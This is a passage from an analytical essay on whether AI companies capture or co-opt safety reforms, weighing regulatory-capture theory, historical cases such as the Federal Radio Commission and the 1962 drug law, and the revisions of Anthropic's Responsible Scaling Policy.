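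The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster objected to explaining a practice by pointing to whoever benefits from it, a habit that often goes with the futility thesis. In *Marxism, Functionalism and Game Theory* (1982), he discussed a remark by Marx about co-optation. Marx wrote that capitalists strengthen their rule when able men without money can rise to join them, much as the medieval Church strengthened its own by recruiting the best minds in the land. Elster argued that a benefit does not by itself explain a practice. Either somebody must have intended the benefit, or the benefit must keep the practice going through a feedback process. Natural selection supplies such a process in biology, but social scientists seldom have an equivalent.

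Scholars of regulation have the same dispute. George Stigler, the economist whose 1971 article made capture a central idea in economics, recommended inferring a law's real purpose from its effects. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss reject that method, citing the economist Roger Noll's warning that it comes close to tautology. Every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for a winner is almost certain to find one. The six signatories may well benefit from an accord that looks like regulation and has no penalties, but that alone does not explain why it has none.

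Critical theorists reasonably reply that power often works without a plan. The sociologist Fred Block argued in *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule* (1977) that governments depend on private investment for jobs and tax revenue. Officials therefore drop reforms that might frighten investors, even if no company has asked them to, and keep harmless ones. This is the kind of feedback process Elster wanted, and it could operate in Washington, where the president sees AI as vital to the stock market. Researchers could test this by checking whether officials' notes show them removing a clause because they feared its effect on investment, and whether governments that depend less on AI investment keep such clauses more often.

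The philosopher G. A. Cohen, defending Marx against Elster, argued that we can have good evidence that a benefit explains a practice before we know how, provided the practice reliably appears where it would bring the benefit. That seems right, but such evidence requires many cases, and the accord is only one.

Some critical theorists distrust the demand for proof because powerful organisations control the records that a proof would need. AI companies do usually own the drafts and emails that could settle an argument about them. This is a reason to demand access to those records, or to look for evidence that companies don't control, such as the release dates of their models, but it doesn't make an unproved claim more likely to be true.

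### The parts of Carpenter and Moss's definition

Carpenter and Moss define capture as the process, or its result, by which an industry, through its intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The definition covers both the law and its application. Each part adds to what a critic has to show.

A company can weaken a law's enforcement without changing its text. In *Corralling Capture*, Engstrom suggests that scholars may have looked for capture in the wrong place. American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and take comments, which lets opponents see what is happening. Agencies' decisions to bring or drop individual cases get much less publicity. For an AI law, a researcher should therefore examine the complaints an agency did not pursue as well as the text of the statute.

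The definition requires favours to occur "consistently or repeatedly", so a single favour to an industry is not enough. However, Coglianese points out in The Regulatory Review that scholars have no accepted unit for counting favours. Nobody could yet show that AI companies have captured the accord by this definition, because it is one document a few months old. The evidence would have to come from a series of decisions, including the choice of auditors, the minimum standards promised for January 2027, and later revisions to those standards.

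A critic has to define the public interest precisely enough that someone could show the definition to be wrong. Carpenter and Moss mention two common measures, the repeated choices of democratic majorities and the calculations of welfare economics, but do not choose between them. Carpenter later proposed a more practical standard in ProMarket, the intent of a statute that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. This would work well for judging whether an agency has faithfully applied a law, but it works badly if the industry wrote the law, because the statute's intent is then already skewed toward the industry. The accord has no statute behind it, so its critics must supply their own standard, such as a rule that no company should release a model while a serious finding from an auditor remains unresolved.

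To show that an industry shifted a policy, one has to know what the policy would have been without the industry's influence. Engstrom thinks most claims of capture have trouble establishing this counterfactual, because they depend on an account of what regulation in the public interest would look like without capture, and people can present almost any policy as serving the public.

Showing that an industry influenced a rule means comparing it with the rule officials would have written if the industry had left them alone. Showing that the influence did harm requires a different comparison, easily confused with the first, with the rule that would have been best for the public. Coglianese imagines an industry that lobbies a regulator to weaken a standard and so pays billions of dollars instead of tens of billions. The industry is better off than under the original proposal but worse off than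 with no regulation. If the original proposal would have cost far more than it was worth, the public may have gained too. Lobbying is therefore easier to observe than influence, and even successful influence does not prove harm.

**Intent and action.** The industry must have knowingly pushed the policy in the direction it wanted, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Carpenter and Moss do not accept motive as a substitute for this evidence. They compare a scholar to a detective who learns from neighbours that a father and son argued a few days before the father was murdered. The argument makes the son a suspect, but no jury should convict him on that alone.

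In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the new federal regulator of railroads. He explained in a letter that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing, and that it would come to see things as the railroads did. "The part of wisdom," he wrote, "is not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it." Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as their best evidence that the railroads captured the commission. But Olney was making a prediction, and only the commission's later decisions could show whether he was right. A similar email from an AI executive would be embarrassing and would justify an investigation, but it would not show that the company had captured its regulator.

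Wallach calls this definition "exceptionally demanding", mainly because the public interest is so hard to identify. He notes that Carpenter and Moss concede in a footnote that probably no case meets it without controversy. The closest case they offer is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could enter the American market. A Justice Department official told a Senate hearing in 1975 that such agencies generally used their discretion to favour the companies they regulated. But Carpenter and Moss found the airlines' own intent and action hard to prove.

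A standard of proof that almost no case can meet will miss some real cases of capture. Carpenter and Moss accept this because they think scholars currently diagnose capture far too often. Their standard is sensible for an academic finding that an industry has corrupted its regulator, but it would be a poor rule for a legislature deciding whether to make audits compulsory. A legislature has to act on incomplete evidence and can reasonably guard against capture before anyone has proved it.

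The definition is also stricter than many critics of AI companies need. Co-optation, unlike capture, does not require bad intent, and the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described can happen without a plan. A critic who claims only that a company's conduct stayed the same can prove it from the conduct alone, but must then drop the accusation that the company planned the result.

### When a captured rule is still worth having

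Proof that an industry weakened a rule would not show that the public would be better off without the rule. Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture, which reduces a regulation's value but still leaves the public better off than with no regulation, from strong capture, which makes the regulation worse than none or means it should be replaced completely. Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* expresses the distinction as a formula. A rule with benefits *B*, costs *K* and a loss from capture *C* is worth keeping if *B* − *K* − *C* is at least as large as a cutoff, which depends on the alternative.

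In an invented example, a rule has benefits of 100 and costs of 60. The cutoff is 0, which means the alternative is no rule.

| | No capture | Weak capture | Strong capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits (*B*) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Costs (*K*) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Loss from capture (*C*) | 0 | 20 | 50 |
| Net value | 40 | 20 | −10 |

The rule does harm if the industry's influence reduces its net value to the public by more than 40. A loss of 20 would halve that value but leave the rule useful, while a loss of 50 would make it harmful.

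How far an industry has bent a rule therefore doesn't determine whether the rule is still worth having. A rule with benefits of 100 and costs of 95 becomes harmful if it loses only 10 of its benefits, but a rule with benefits of 500 and costs of 100 can lose 250 and still have a net benefit of 150.

The cutoff matters a great deal for AI. If the realistic alternative to the accord is nothing, even a badly weakened accord may be worth having. But suppose Congress would otherwise pass a law with a net value of 30. The cutoff is then 30 and the dividing line falls to a loss of 10, so the weakly captured rule in the table, with a net value of 20, is no longer good enough. Critics who call the accord worthless and defenders who call it better than nothing may agree about its content and disagree only about what Congress would do without it.

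Real numbers would be very hard to find, since most of the benefits of an AI safety rule would be accidents that did not happen. The formula is still useful because it shows which quantity people are arguing about. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare and that most regulation suffers from weak capture at worst. Their guess is informed, but it is based mainly on American agencies and may not hold for a voluntary agreement without a regulator.

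### Two diagnoses that weakened on inspection

#### The Federal Radio Commission

In 1927, the US Congress created the Federal Radio Commission to bring order to a crowded radio spectrum. The commission began with public hearings and reallocated 732 stations, according to its first annual report (1927). It also declined to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters. Later scholars, notably the economist Thomas Hazlett, treated this decision as a classic case of capture. In their account, established broadcasters opposed a wider band because it would admit competitors, and the commission gave them what they wanted.

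The account fits the motive and the outcome. In *Rethinking the Role of History in Law & Economics*, Moss and Lackow (2008) searched the record for evidence against it as well as for it. They found that every major interest group, not just the broadcasters, had publicly opposed a wider band, and that the broadcasters were divided at the hearings. Hazlett had relied heavily on one source, the magazine *Radio Broadcast*. Wallach summarises a later version of the research, in which engineers feared interference, amateurs did not want to lose more of the spectrum, and some broadcasters were among the strongest supporters of expansion. Manufacturers worried that stations on new wavelengths would make the radio sets they had already sold obsolete, as ProMarket also notes.

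Moss and Carpenter conclude that the evidence of capture in this episode is "essentially zero". This is perhaps a little strong, because we can't tell from the positions groups took at a public hearing what they said in private, and several of the groups had money at stake. A company that wanted to start a new station could still say that the existing industry had kept it out. But that would be a different claim from the original one, and it would need more support than the fact that the broadcasters got what some of them wanted. When nearly everyone asks a regulator for the same decision, we can't tell from the decision whom the regulator was serving.

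#### The Minerals Management Service

The second case looked much stronger. The U.S. Minerals Management Service regulated offshore drilling and collected the federal government's oil and gas revenue. In April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig caught fire in the Gulf of Mexico, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil leaked. Investigators had already found that some of the agency's employees had accepted gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with people in the industry. Carrigan (2014) writes in *Captured by Disaster?* that the agency at first glance presented perhaps the clearest case of capture in recent history.

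Carrigan's own research weakened that diagnosis. He found that most of the worst behaviour took place in the revenue-collection unit, which was centred in Colorado, while the drilling regulators worked mainly near the Gulf, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011). He also found that presidents, Congress and the public had pressed the agency for years to increase energy production. Congress paid close attention to the agency's revenue but little to its regulation. On this view, the agency was following political instructions when it opened 5.8 million acres of the Gulf to drilling. *Why Agencies Fail*, a commentary on the spill, similarly argued that the agency was doing what the region's own members of Congress wanted when it sped up BP's permit.

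Some evidence of capture remains. Honigsberg (2011), in *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster*, points to permits that the agency issued in violation of its own rules, hundreds of exemptions, and regulations that it let the companies draft. The drafting is the kind of industry action that Carpenter and Moss ask for as evidence, and the misconduct in Colorado is irrelevant to it. The geographical separation was also imperfect, since *The New York Times* reported in May 2010 on fraternising and drug use at an office in Louisiana. And if oil companies persuaded Congress to demand more drilling, their influence may have come earlier in the process. Carrigan accepts that regulatory failures contributed to the spill, but his evidence shows that a disaster and a scandal at the same agency are not enough to prove that one caused the other, or that the industry caused both.

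Moss co-wrote both the demanding definition and the new history of the radio decision, and Carrigan's chapter appeared in the book Moss edited with Carpenter. Neither case was chosen at random, and other well-known diagnoses might hold up under the same scrutiny. Still, critics of AI companies currently rely on evidence much like what failed here, including benefits to the industry, friendly contacts with officials and bad results.

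### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Carpenter (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, argues that much of the research on capture suffers from observational equivalence, which means that rival explanations predict the same observed facts. Scholars have often shown that an agency's decisions match what the industry wanted, but the agency could also have made those decisions because it was representing voters, because it had good reasons to give weight to certain features of the firms, or because the public and the industry happened to want the same thing. Wallach similarly complains that the data in a study of rulemaking at the US Department of Transportation cannot distinguish illegitimate capture from businesses winning arguments on the merits.

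A different kind of observation might solve the problem, though more data of the same sort won't. Critics noticed that American mine-safety regulators were lenient until an accident made the news, and inferred that the industry controlled them. The political scientists Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer thought the regulators might instead be following the elected government of the day. If so, enforcement should change when political leadership changes, even if the industry does not. Gordon and Hafer found that political appointees measurably affected enforcement, beyond the industry's influence.

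Bayes' rule shows how much an observation should shift the odds between two explanations. The probability of the observation if the first explanation is true is divided by its probability if the second is true, and the previous odds are multiplied by that ratio. Suppose an AI company faces a new law, and someone starts with even odds between two explanations. One is co-optation, in which the company has secured a law that will leave its conduct unchanged. The other is that the law will make the company change, and the company accepts this because it wants its competitors to face the same rules. All the probabilities below are invented.

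| Observation | Probability under co-optation | Probability under the rival | Belief in co-optation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company supports the law | 0.8 | 0.6 | 57% |
| The company does not support the law | 0.2 | 0.4 | 33% |
| Researchers prove that the company had the binding clause removed | 0.5 | 0.05 | 91% |
| Researchers look for such proof and do not find it | 0.5 | 0.95 | 34% |

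The company's support for a reform is very weak evidence of co-optation. Support is likely if the company is co-opting the reform, but it is also quite likely if the company has accepted real change, so the odds of co-optation move only from 1:1 to 4:3. Proof that the company had the binding clause removed is less likely to turn up, even if the company is guilty, because it may have left no record. But such proof would be very surprising if the company had accepted real change, so finding it would move the odds to 10:1.

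The table also shows why acceptance and refusal can't both count as confirmation. If the company's support for the law raises the probability of co-optation, its failure to support the law must lower it. Likewise, a critic who would count the removal of a clause as strong evidence has to become less confident if a thorough search of the documents finds nothing. The drop is smaller than the rise would have been, which allows for Ramanna's point that subtle influence can escape detection.

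The results depend on the starting odds and on the invented probabilities. Someone who started by giving co-optation a 10 per cent chance would reach only 53 per cent after the proof about the clause. A company might also have asked for the removal because the clause was technically unworkable. If that happened often enough to raise the probability under the rival explanation from 0.05 to 0.25, someone who started at even odds would reach 67 per cent instead of 91. Two people who disagree about a case can at least write down these probabilities and see which one they disagree about.

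### A checklist for critics and defenders

Scholars disagree about whether a causal claim needs a known mechanism. *Evidential Pluralism in the Social Sciences* argues that one must establish both a correlation and a mechanism. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Mechanisms* holds that one can know that one thing causes another without knowing how. For AI companies, the answer should depend on the claim. A good comparison could show that audits change conduct even if nobody understands why. A charge of capture always needs a mechanism, because it is partly a claim about what the industry did. In most disputes about AI the comparisons are poor, so evidence of a mechanism matters more.

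Anyone who claims that companies have absorbed a reform, or that the reform has worked, should be able to answer five questions.

1. **Outcome.** Which conduct or rule should have changed or stayed the same, and by what date?
2. **Counterfactual.** What would have happened without the reform, or without the industry's influence, and what supports that estimate?
3. **Mechanism.** Through what steps did the reform, or the company, produce the result?
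4. **Rival explanation.** What else could have produced the same facts, and which observation would tell the two apart?
5. **Refuting result.** What finding, fixed in advance, would make the person withdraw the claim?

The six signatories promised to hire external auditors. A critic might predict that by the end of 2027 no signatory will have delayed or restricted a model because of an auditor's finding. The critic would compare the signatories' behaviour with their own before the accord and with that of developers that did not sign it. The critic would also expect managers to limit what the auditors could see or keep bad reports from the board. The main rival explanation is that the models were sound and the auditors found nothing serious, so the critic would need to know what the auditors had reported. If two companies that had made no earlier pledge held back models after serious findings,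 the critic should give up the claim.

A defender who says that the audits work has to meet the same requirements. Counting auditors or published reports would not be enough, because the claim is about conduct. A delayed release would count only if the defender could show that the company would otherwise have gone ahead, since OpenAI had cancelled a release before it signed the accord. The defender should also be able to trace the decision from the auditor's finding to the board and rule out a commercial reason for the delay. If auditors reported serious problems at several companies and every model came out on schedule and unchanged, the defender should give up the claim. If the companies keep the auditors' findings secret, neither the critic nor the defender will have the evidence to prove their case.

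## Case histories and fieldwork inside companies

Companies hold most of the records that could settle whether they co-opt reforms, but some evidence is already public. AI companies publish dated versions of their safety frameworks, and some of their staff have talked to researchers.

In process tracing, a researcher uses evidence like this to choose between rival explanations of a single case. The researcher works out what traces each explanation should have left, and in what order, then looks for them. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named the two main tests in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997).

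A hoop test checks for evidence that must exist if a claim is true. Suppose an AI company says it delayed a model because of an auditor's report. If the report came after the decision to delay, the claim is false. The claim passes the test if the report came first, but the company may still have had another reason for the delay.

A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be very surprising unless the claim were true, such as minutes showing that executives who had approved the release changed their minds after reading the report. Those minutes would nearly prove the claim, but failing to find them would be much weaker evidence against it, as with the removed clause in the earlier probability example.

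### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, a few months before OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic (2023) wrote that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to protect them. The company expected these commitments to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might start to matter within a year or two.

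In a footnote, Anthropic said it would not treat a model as safer merely because other companies' models were just as dangerous. Their danger, it wrote, "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose the same risk.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, has no general pledge to pause. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally".

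Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. For now, it defines these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

- Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
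- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

The first promise therefore does not apply if Anthropic has a close rival, and the second does not apply if even one competitor is careless. Both conditions could plausibly hold at once, in which case neither promise would apply.

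Anthropic also took on new duties. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than "hard commitments". Outside experts must review a Risk Report if it covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out important information. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models make the risk unavoidable, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve the report.

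Anthropic's dated list of versions (2026) and the policies themselves show how the commitments changed.

| Effective date | Version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | 1.0 | Pledges to pause, and promises to define the tests for each level before training models at the level below |
| 15 October 2024 | 2.0 | Keeps the pledge, replaces fixed tests with a general argument that a model is well below the danger threshold, and allows six months between full assessments instead of three |
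| 31 March 2025 | 2.1 | Adds thresholds for weapons development and AI research, and drops the promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 14 May 2025 | 2.2 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the thieves that third-level security must stop |
| 24 February 2026 | 3.0 | Drops the general pledge to pause, and adds Risk Reports, the roadmap and the promises that depend on competitors |
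| 2 April 2026 | 3.1 | Clarifies the AI-research threshold and states that the company remains free to pause |
| 29 April 2026 | 3.2 | Lets the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 26 May 2026 | 3.3 | Revises the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 8 July 2026 | 3.4 | Keeps the appendix on competitors |

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* states that the company is free to pause, which is not a commitment to pause. Any company has that freedom, and OpenAI paused some of its own work in 2026. Later versions have strengthened outside review somewhat, but version 3.4 (2026) still includes the appendix on competitors.

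#### The company's reasons and its critics' reading

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if one company paused to build safeguards while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do useful safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen".

In announcing version 3.0 (2026), Anthropic gave three further reasons. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models by then passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had acted more slowly than the company had hoped in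 2023. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest security requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called protection against the most capable states "currently not possible".

Critics saw a promise that failed once keeping it became burdensome. Writing for the watchdog group the Midas Project, Brittney Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies which write their own rules and judge their own compliance will predictably weaken those rules. She cites a July 2024 article in which Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that such policies "will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Because they made this prediction before the rewrite, it deserves more weight than an explanation a critic came up with afterward.

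Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the policy change as a question of trust, because Anthropic had gone back on a commitment not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), an Anthropic employee who advocated the rewrite, replied that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. He conceded that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself. He also asked critics to judge each revision on its merits. One commenter on the post recalled that almost every Anthropic employee he had asked had told him to hold the company to the policy as an explicit commitment.

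### Testing three explanations

Anthropic may have adopted the pledge for show. It may have intended to keep the pledge but abandoned it under competitive pressure. Or it may have learned that the pledge was badly designed and replaced it with a better one.

If the policy was co-opted from the start, it should never have made Anthropic do anything burdensome that it would otherwise have avoided. The best evidence against this hypothesis dates from May 2025, when the company switched on its third-level safeguards. These included classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it did this as a precaution, without being sure that a model had crossed the threshold. A company that wanted the policy only for appearances could have used that doubt as a reason to wait.

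The explanation is not ruled out, because the account is Anthropic's own and the company also says that the safeguards came at a reasonable cost. It might have built the classifiers anyway to protect its reputation. Version 2.2 also narrowed the security standard in the same month that the company first had to meet it. Anthropic's reason was that the few employees able to steal a model did not add much to the risks in question. That may be true, but the timing also fits a company weakening a standard it was about to miss.

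A weaker form of the explanation holds that Anthropic's leaders kept a way out of the company's commitments and let others believe there was none. The 2023 text already had a narrow one, which allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly. By October 2024 a footnote also covered the case of any developer passing a threshold without comparable safeguards, and in version 3.0 competitors' behaviour became part of the main promises. This widening fits gradual erosion better than a plan fixed in 2023. A 2023 memo saying the company would never honour a costly pause would be a smoking gun for co-optation, but no such memo is public.

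If competition eroded the pledge, competition must have been strong before February 2026 and the pledge must have been close to restricting what the company could do. Both appear to be true. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its newest model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher.

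Crossing that threshold would not by itself have forced a pause. At that point, version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required third-level security, which the company had already activated, and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. But the next threshold, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, required security against state-level thieves, so the pledge was getting closer to constraining Anthropic when the company dropped it.

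The two remaining promises to delay are stronger evidence, because they depend on how far ahead Anthropic is. A company that had merely found its thresholds too vague would have no reason to add that condition. Competition clearly shaped the new policy, as Anthropic itself says. But we can't tell from the wording whether Anthropic feared losing money or sincerely believed that pausing alone would make the world less safe, because it would have written the same text in either case.

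**Revision after learning.** A revision belongs here if the company learned something before making the change and the new policy responds to it. Some revisions clearly qualify. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, that some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that tests in one area were not designed to provide the safety margin its policy called for. It then relaxed the relevant rules, arguing that rushing made tests worse and that nobody could yet calculate the margin reliably. Those are plausible lessons, but a company that relaxes a rule each time it breaks one will always look compliant.

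Ambiguous thresholds explain why Anthropic replaced fixed lists of safeguards with general arguments for safety, but not why it dropped the pause. In version 2.1, the company had already committed to treating a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was safely below it. Competition was not a new consideration in 2026 either, since Anthropic had addressed it in the 2023 footnote and ruled out using competitors' models to excuse its own.

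In 2023 Anthropic hoped to be coordinating with governments by the time the most demanding safeguards were necessary. By 2026 it could have learned that governments were not going to help. This is a real lesson, but it meant facing competitors without that help, so it supports the erosion explanation as much as the learning explanation.

On the public evidence, erosion under competition best explains the loss of the pledge, while learning explains many of the smaller changes. Deliberate co-optation from the start is the weakest of the three explanations. Critics can still say, with some justification, that the company followed the policy while that was easy and weakened it before that became hard. Gallagher also quotes Karnofsky as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think the company had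 made unreasonable judgements as a result, but outsiders cannot check this.

Several internal documents could change this verdict:

- Drafts and emails from 2023 about the pause clause would show whether its authors expected to honour it.
- The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust, so the minutes of those discussions should show which reasons carried weight.
- Internal capability reports on the models of late 2025 and early 2026 would show how near the company thought it was to a forced pause.
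- Estimates of what a pause would cost, and anything the company told investors about the pledge, would help to separate commercial fear from the argument about safety.

Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. If she is right, the enforceable document required little, and Anthropic's detailed promises were in a policy without legal force. Anthropic could reply that it wanted to keep a voluntary policy about catastrophe separate from a growing list of legal duties, as it states in version 3.0. Whatever the motive, the law did not stop the company from withdrawing the pledge a few weeks later.

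### What staff tell researchers

Interviews with employees can reveal things about a company that its published policies do not. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who do "responsible AI" work. This work includes testing AI systems for unfair treatment, explaining the systems' decisions and protecting privacy. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 studies. Surveys were used in 28 and workshops in 26, and some studies used more than one method. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people at their work, and only two ran controlled experiments.

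More than 120 of the studies found that companies gave this work lower priority than the rest of AI development. Staff described understaffed teams and evaluations that had to fit a product team's schedule. Managers often resisted tests that would cost money or delay a launch. Many staff worried that their work was turning into box-ticking because nobody gave them time to do it properly. This is the kind of decoupling Meyer and Rowan described.

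According to Deng and colleagues, staff try to win support in four main ways. They make the work easier, connect it to long-term profit and reputation, point to customer demand, or warn of legal trouble. Regulation seems especially effective. Practitioners used existing and expected laws to justify budgets, and some companies created policies and roles before any regulator could enforce a rule. This suggests that the prospect of a law changes what companies do, although a new role or policy may be symbolic.

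The review also contains evidence that companies use responsible AI for publicity. Two of the studies, by Metcalf and colleagues (2019) and Mittal and colleagues (2024), describe organisations that adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations and did not address the underlying harms. A third, by Hadley and colleagues (2024), found companies that adopted ethical practices only when this suited the business, as Boltanski and Chiapello would predict. But the review does not estimate how many companies behave in these ways, so it does not show that such behaviour is typical.

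Other findings give critics less support. In the early studies, a few enthusiasts mostly improvised fairness testing, and some developers found bias by accident. Since 2023 researchers have more often found regular procedures, specialised jobs and earlier checks on training data. In some companies, good documentation now counts towards an employee's performance targets. Vaast interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they reported that their field had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Part of the general trend may reflect who gets interviewed, because a company with a responsible-AI team has more people for researchers to interview. Interviewing the same people twice avoids that problem, but Vaast measured their perceptions, which may differ from what their companies did.

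An employee also sees only part of a firm. An engineer whose test was cut short may not know whether executives discussed the risk, had other evidence or ignored it. A policy manager may know about the new review committee but not that engineers work around it. Interviewing several people about the same decision and checking their accounts against the dates of the test and the launch would be much more informative than another general survey of attitudes.

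Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, which gives them good access and a possible conflict of interest. If anything, this makes their least flattering findings more believable. Most of the studies concern older, predictive systems, which is a bigger problem for the argument about frontier AI. The review calls for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where work moves faster and outsiders find it harder to get in.

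#### A study of ethics under competitive pressure

In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and concluded that all four kept visible ethics structures whose influence weakened under competitive pressure. He calls this "ethics suppression" and distinguishes it from ethics washing, in which a company adopts ethical language mainly to look responsible. His evidence includes Google's dismissal of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, and the departure of prominent safety researchers from OpenAI.

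Frimpong studied ethics staff but did not interview any. He worked alone from public documents and press reports, which he acknowledges cannot reveal internal decisions or intentions. He also chose companies partly because they had documented controversies and faced strong competition. That is a reasonable way to develop a concept, but it cannot show that competition weakens ethics. To show that, he would have needed to include companies under less competitive pressure, or companies under equal pressure whose ethics staff kept their authority.

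The Google case also does badly on a hoop test of the claim that the race for generative AI made ethics staff lose their authority, because the best-known dismissals came first. Gebru left in December 2020 and Mitchell in February 2021, well before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off the present race, although Google already had competitors.

Frimpong found less visible evidence of conflict at Microsoft than at Google or OpenAI. He took this as evidence that even mature governance remains exposed to pressure. It could equally show that mature governance works, or that Microsoft keeps its disagreements private. If open conflict and its absence both count as support for the theory, the Microsoft case cannot test it. A record of how often the company's reviewers asked for changes, and how often product teams made them, would provide a test.

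### The 1962 drug law

Some reforms do change an industry, and the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, the American drug law of 1962, are one example. Under a 1938 law, a company had to give the Food and Drug Administration evidence that a new drug was safe, but could start selling it if the agency did not object within a set period. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the industry since 1959, mainly over prices. Then thalidomide, a sedative sold widely in Europe, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the agency, had kept it off the American market, and the publicity helped Congress pass the amendments.

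The new law changed what a company had to do before it could sell a drug.

1. It had to give the agency its research plan before testing the drug on people, and the researchers generally had to obtain the patients' informed consent.
2. It had to provide "substantial evidence", from adequate and well-controlled studies, that the drug worked as well as being safe.
3. It had to wait for the agency's approval, since silence no longer counted as permission.

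Congress also applied the test of effectiveness to drugs that had come onto the market since 1938. Expert panels from the National Academy of Sciences reviewed more than 3,000 products, and the agency eventually judged about a thousand of them ineffective. Some companies resisted, including Upjohn, which went to court to keep selling Panalba, a profitable combination of antibiotics that the panels had rejected. It lost in 1970 and had to withdraw the drug. Because Upjohn gave up a profitable product only after losing in court, the case is close to smoking-gun evidence that the reform changed what the company did, rather than relabelling what it already planned to do.

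The best-known criticism of the law also holds that it affected the industry. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that roughly 40 new chemical entities, meaning drugs with an active ingredient not previously sold in the United States, were introduced each year between 1951 and 1962, and about 16 a year in the rest of the 1960s. To estimate how many there would have been without the law, he used data from the earlier years to build a model that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the market. The model predicted no such fall, so he attributed the whole decline to the law. He also found little sign that the law had reduced the share of new drugs that were ineffective, and concluded that consumers had lost more than they gained.

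Other researchers disputed how much of the fall the law caused. The number of new drugs had peaked around 1959 and was already falling when Congress acted. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain and found that new drugs per dollar of research had fallen in both countries, but about twice as steeply in the United States. This suggests that the law caused a substantial part of the American decline, but not all of it. The comparison is imperfect because Britain introduced its own, milder safety review after thalidomide.

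Daniel Carpenter's history of the agency, *Reputation and Power* (2010), reports that reviewers had begun to ask for evidence of effectiveness in the 1950s. Some of the effect attributed to the law may therefore have started before it passed, which complicates the comparison of dates. Peltzman's count also gives a useless variation on an existing drug the same weight as a cure. If most of the missing drugs were useless variations, the count overstates what patients lost.

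None of this supports the claim that industries always absorb reform. The dispute is about how much the law changed conduct and whether the change was worthwhile, since a reform can be fully effective in changing conduct and still be a mistake.

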